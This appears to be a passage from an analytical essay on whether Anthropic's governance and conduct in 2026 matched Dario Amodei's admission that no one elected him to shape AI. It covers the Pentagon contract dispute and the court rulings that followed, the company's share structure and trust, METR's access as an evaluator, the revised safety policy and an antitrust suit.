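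Anthropic argues in its defence that others would build the technology anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Amodei told Cooper that AI was an experiment and that Anthropic was "trying to put bumpers or guardrails" on it. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy tying stronger safeguards to more capable models, and it says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since adopted similar approaches.

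This defence assumes that powerful AI would arrive about as soon without Anthropic. That was doubtful in Amodei's OpenAI years. Hao reports that Google's leaders resisted building a single giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and that Chinese companies began spending heavily only after ChatGPT's release. By November 2025 the assumption was much more plausible, because several rich companies knew how to build frontier models and would have carried on without Anthropic. But it becomes less plausible again the further ahead Anthropic gets, because a leading company brings the date forward and pushes its rivals to catch up.

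The defence also assumes that Anthropic does more to make its rivals safer than to speed them up. Rivals have copied its safety policies, which supports this, but nobody has a good way to weigh those policies against the extra competition. Anthropic is also making the estimate itself, and it benefits if the estimate is favourable.

Another difficulty is that every frontier company can use the same argument. OpenAI and Anthropic can each point to the other, and the race looks inevitable to each company partly because the others have reasoned the same way. This is a good argument for a rule that binds them all, and Amodei asked for such a rule on *60 Minutes*. Someone can consistently take part in a race and want everyone in it to be slowed down. Amodei would plainly be a hypocrite if he wanted this only for his competitors, but his proposals include Anthropic.

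Consistency doesn't settle what Amodei owes other people in the meantime. A landlord who tells his tenants that the stairs are rotten is more honest than one who keeps quiet, and the tenants are better off knowing, but he still has to mend the stairs and can no longer claim ignorance. Amodei's "No one" is a similar admission. He can't pass a federal law, but he can decide how fast Anthropic moves and how much outsiders get to see. Having admitted that he holds this power without a mandate, he has more to explain when he uses it.

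### Elected officials and paying customers

Other critics thought Amodei had conceded too much. One Slashdot reader doubted that Congress or federal agencies were equipped to shape AI, and argued that both should apply existing law evenly and act only once a particular use of AI had proved harmful. Another said that donors often wrote legislation and legislators merely approved it.

Amodei accepts part of this. In his June 2026 essay he conceded that regulators often lack the information they need, and that regulation is often "both ineffective and burdensome". Elected officials might well make worse technical decisions than he would, but voters can remove a senator who decides badly, and they can't remove Amodei. Legislators also don't have to make the technical decisions themselves. Under SB 53, each large company writes its own safety framework, and a state department reviews the law's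 main definitions every year.

Waiting for harm before acting is sensible when the harm is small and someone can reverse it. The Slashdot reader assumed AI's harms would be like this, describing AI as mostly computers that do paperwork and that people could shut off if necessary. Amodei is worried about biological weapons and systems that escape control, where the first failure might do great harm. They disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, and a better theory of democracy wouldn't resolve that.

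Another reader thought no vote was necessary, because "there is no rule that makes you use it" and anyone unhappy with one company could choose a competitor or do without. Someone else asked who had elected Toru Iwatani to make *Pac-Man*, but that game mostly affected people who had paid to play it. Customers' choices do give a company a kind of permission, but only from the customers. The organisations that hackers used Claude to attack had not agreed to that risk by buying a subscription. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so when Claude takes over a job, the employee is usually affected by a choice the employer made.

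## Did Anthropic's conduct over the next year match the remark?

Anthropic's conduct only partly matched the remark. In the year after the broadcast, it let outsiders see more of its work and asked Congress for laws that would bind it. But it gave up control over very few of its own decisions, and its founders arranged to hold more formal power. The hardest test came in February 2026, when the US military, a customer, wanted to be free to use Claude for purposes that Amodei would not allow. He refused an elected government's demand on only his company's authority.

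### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had willingly supplied the military. Amodei says in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the company was the first AI company to put its models on the government's classified cloud, and that the armed forces used Claude for cyber work and combat support. But Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which fire without any human involvement.

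In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no American company had received the label before.

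Officials also distrusted the company over a specific incident. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding.

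### Why should a private company set the limits?

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked Amodei a harder version of Cooper's question. She asked why Americans should trust the head of a private company, instead of the federal government, to make these decisions.

Amodei first argued that Anthropic, as a private company, could "choose to sell or not sell whatever we want", and that a government that disliked its terms could hire another contractor. He added that Anthropic was a good judge of what its own models could do reliably, and that a weapon that chose its own targets might shoot civilians or American troops. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, since adversaries might build them, and he had offered to help the department develop prototypes in a controlled setting.

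His argument about surveillance rested on a gap in the law. The government can buy data that private firms have collected on Americans' movements and political affiliation, and AI can now turn it into profiles of individuals. He said this "actually isn't illegal" because before AI nobody could do much with so much data, and neither Congress nor the courts had caught up with the technology.

He agreed with Kent that the arrangement was "not tenable" in the long term and said Congress should settle both questions. But he said Congress was slow, and until it acted somebody had to "draw a line in the sand".

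Kent pointed out that Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, whereas the computing power that goes into AI models doubles every four months. Kent said that the government would then never catch up. Amodei answered that "there's only catching up once", because the issues were few. This was his weakest reply. A technology that improves this quickly will probably raise a third issue and a fourth, and each time Anthropic could say that the law was behind and that the company had to decide for now.

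### A refusal or a veto?

The case against Amodei begins with his own point that nobody elected him. Voters elected Trump, the Senate confirmed Hegseth, and Congress decides what surveillance is lawful. Amodei accepted that buying bulk data was legal, so he was putting his view of what the law should be ahead of the law as it stood. He thought Congress hadn't caught up, but it is hard to tell from outside whether that was so or Congress had chosen to leave the practice alone.

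Thayer (2026) makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that becomes essential to military work and then "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

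On the other side, a supplier that withholds its product doesn't forbid anything, and the Pentagon remained free to build autonomous weapons or buy bulk data without Claude. Elected officials can make and carry out laws, but a company doesn't normally have to sell to them on whatever terms they choose. A promise to allow "any lawful use" sets no limit where the law sets none, so any limit had to be written into the contract. Someone who worries about a few people holding too much power also has good reason to worry about a government with millions of drones. Amodei asked about such an army "who is holding the button and who can say no".

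Whether Amodei's refusal worked as a veto depends largely on how easily the military could replace Claude, and his arguments on this point are in tension. He said there were other providers, but also that officers had told him losing Claude would set them back six months, a year or perhaps longer. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, about seven months after the ultimatum, the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work elsewhere. The disruption was real but temporary, so Amodei's stand was closer to a refusal than to a veto.

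The refusal was partly consistent with what Amodei told Cooper. He said that Congress should decide, and in June he proposed laws on both uses that would take the decision from him. But the refusal itself kept the decision with Anthropic when the government wanted to take it away.

### The courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because the government had used two different statutes. Amodei had told CBS that the effect on the company would be "fairly small", but he was talking about the label's narrow legal reach, before customers had time to react. Two days after suing, Anthropic gave the appeals court in Washington evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the larger figures are right, his refusal was expensive, which makes it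 harder to dismiss as marketing.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the company's two designations as a supply chain risk. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." Michael replied that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, and the second designation did remain in force.

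On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this requires no bad motive, because the law concerns only a company's actions. Anthropic's lawyers had argued that Claude had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one for ever. It also rejected the claim that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, finding that he excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

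Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters more for Amodei's remark than the dispute over the statute does. Anthropic can still refuse to sell under the ruling, but any military supplier that refuses now stands to lose much more. The added power also goes to a cabinet secretary, not to Congress, where Amodei wanted it. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials argued the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

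On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Amodei has offered the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example of a check on company power. Its one important power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The four are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben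 Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust agreement is not public, and in early October the trust had filled three of its four board seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a representative of investors. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote if the board split evenly, so the trust's directors could not outvote the other three while the fourth seat was empty.

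Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and also the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
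| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The founders' single share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic sells, so public investors will generally be unable to change any result. Amodei doesn't control the share alone. A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote it, and if they can't, it follows the public's vote. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

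The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, and that its purpose was to protect them from outside shareholders. There is a decent argument for that protection, because shareholders who wanted faster returns might push the company to spend less on safety, and nobody elected them either. Still, less than a year after Amodei told Cooper that he was uncomfortable with a few people making the decisions, he and six colleagues arranged to keep a majority of the votes in a company they were taking public.

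The trust doesn't balance this as well as its control of the board suggests. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences Claude mainly by choosing who supervises the people who build it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

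The trust takes one decision away from Anthropic's managers, which is who fills most of the seats on the board that can dismiss them. But the share structure moves power towards the founders.

### METR's staff inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

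METR soon used this freedom. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that controlled its evaluators would be unlikely to publish that. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. It also suggests that a redaction can be narrow in words and still remove a lot of evidence.

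Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. METR's findings may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

METR's access reduced Anthropic's control over only one decision, whether the public hears about an unwelcome finding on the company's safety. Anthropic still decides what to do about the finding, because METR can't stop a model.

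### Money, promises and pressure

Most of the remaining evidence comes from February 2026, the month of the Pentagon's ultimatum. On 12 February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. A rival group, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million to support candidates who want lighter rules, partly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic was helping the side with less money, and the candidates it helped might vote to restrict it. But the gift is also an example of the problem Amodei described, because it let a few people at a very rich company influence who would write the rules for their own industry. The gift did not take any decisions away from Anthropic, though it may affect who is elected to Congress, which could do so.

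Anthropic's safety policy gives clearer evidence against the company. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, it published a third version without that promise. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

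Kaplan's argument is reasonable, and the new policy did add regular public reports on risk. But the old promise was supposed to restrain Anthropic even when that hurt the company, and Anthropic removed it without needing anyone else's permission. This supports Amodei's case better than anything he said on television, because it shows that a company can drop its own rules whenever it wants.

Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, had resigned two weeks earlier. His letter about the pressure to set values aside carries some weight because he had worked on the safeguards himself. But he named no particular decision that went wrong, so the letter is weak evidence about any one choice. Amodei's admission of "incredible" commercial pressure, made the same month, is stronger evidence because it was against his interest. Neither statement changed who makes the decisions,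 but both suggest that customers and competitors already limit what Anthropic's leaders feel able to choose.

The securities filing supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz interpreted it to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would admit evaluators without waiting for other companies, but would slow down further only if the whole industry did.

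### The antitrust suit

An industry-wide slowdown also poses an antitrust problem. On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

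The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, though it gives much less protection to those who privately agree to hold back their products. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

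The suit has not yet taken any decision away from Anthropic, but it challenges the part of Amodei's September plan that least fits his remark, in which the companies would agree among themselves how fast AI should advance. If the subscribers win, each company can still set its own pace, but any common limit will have to come from the government.
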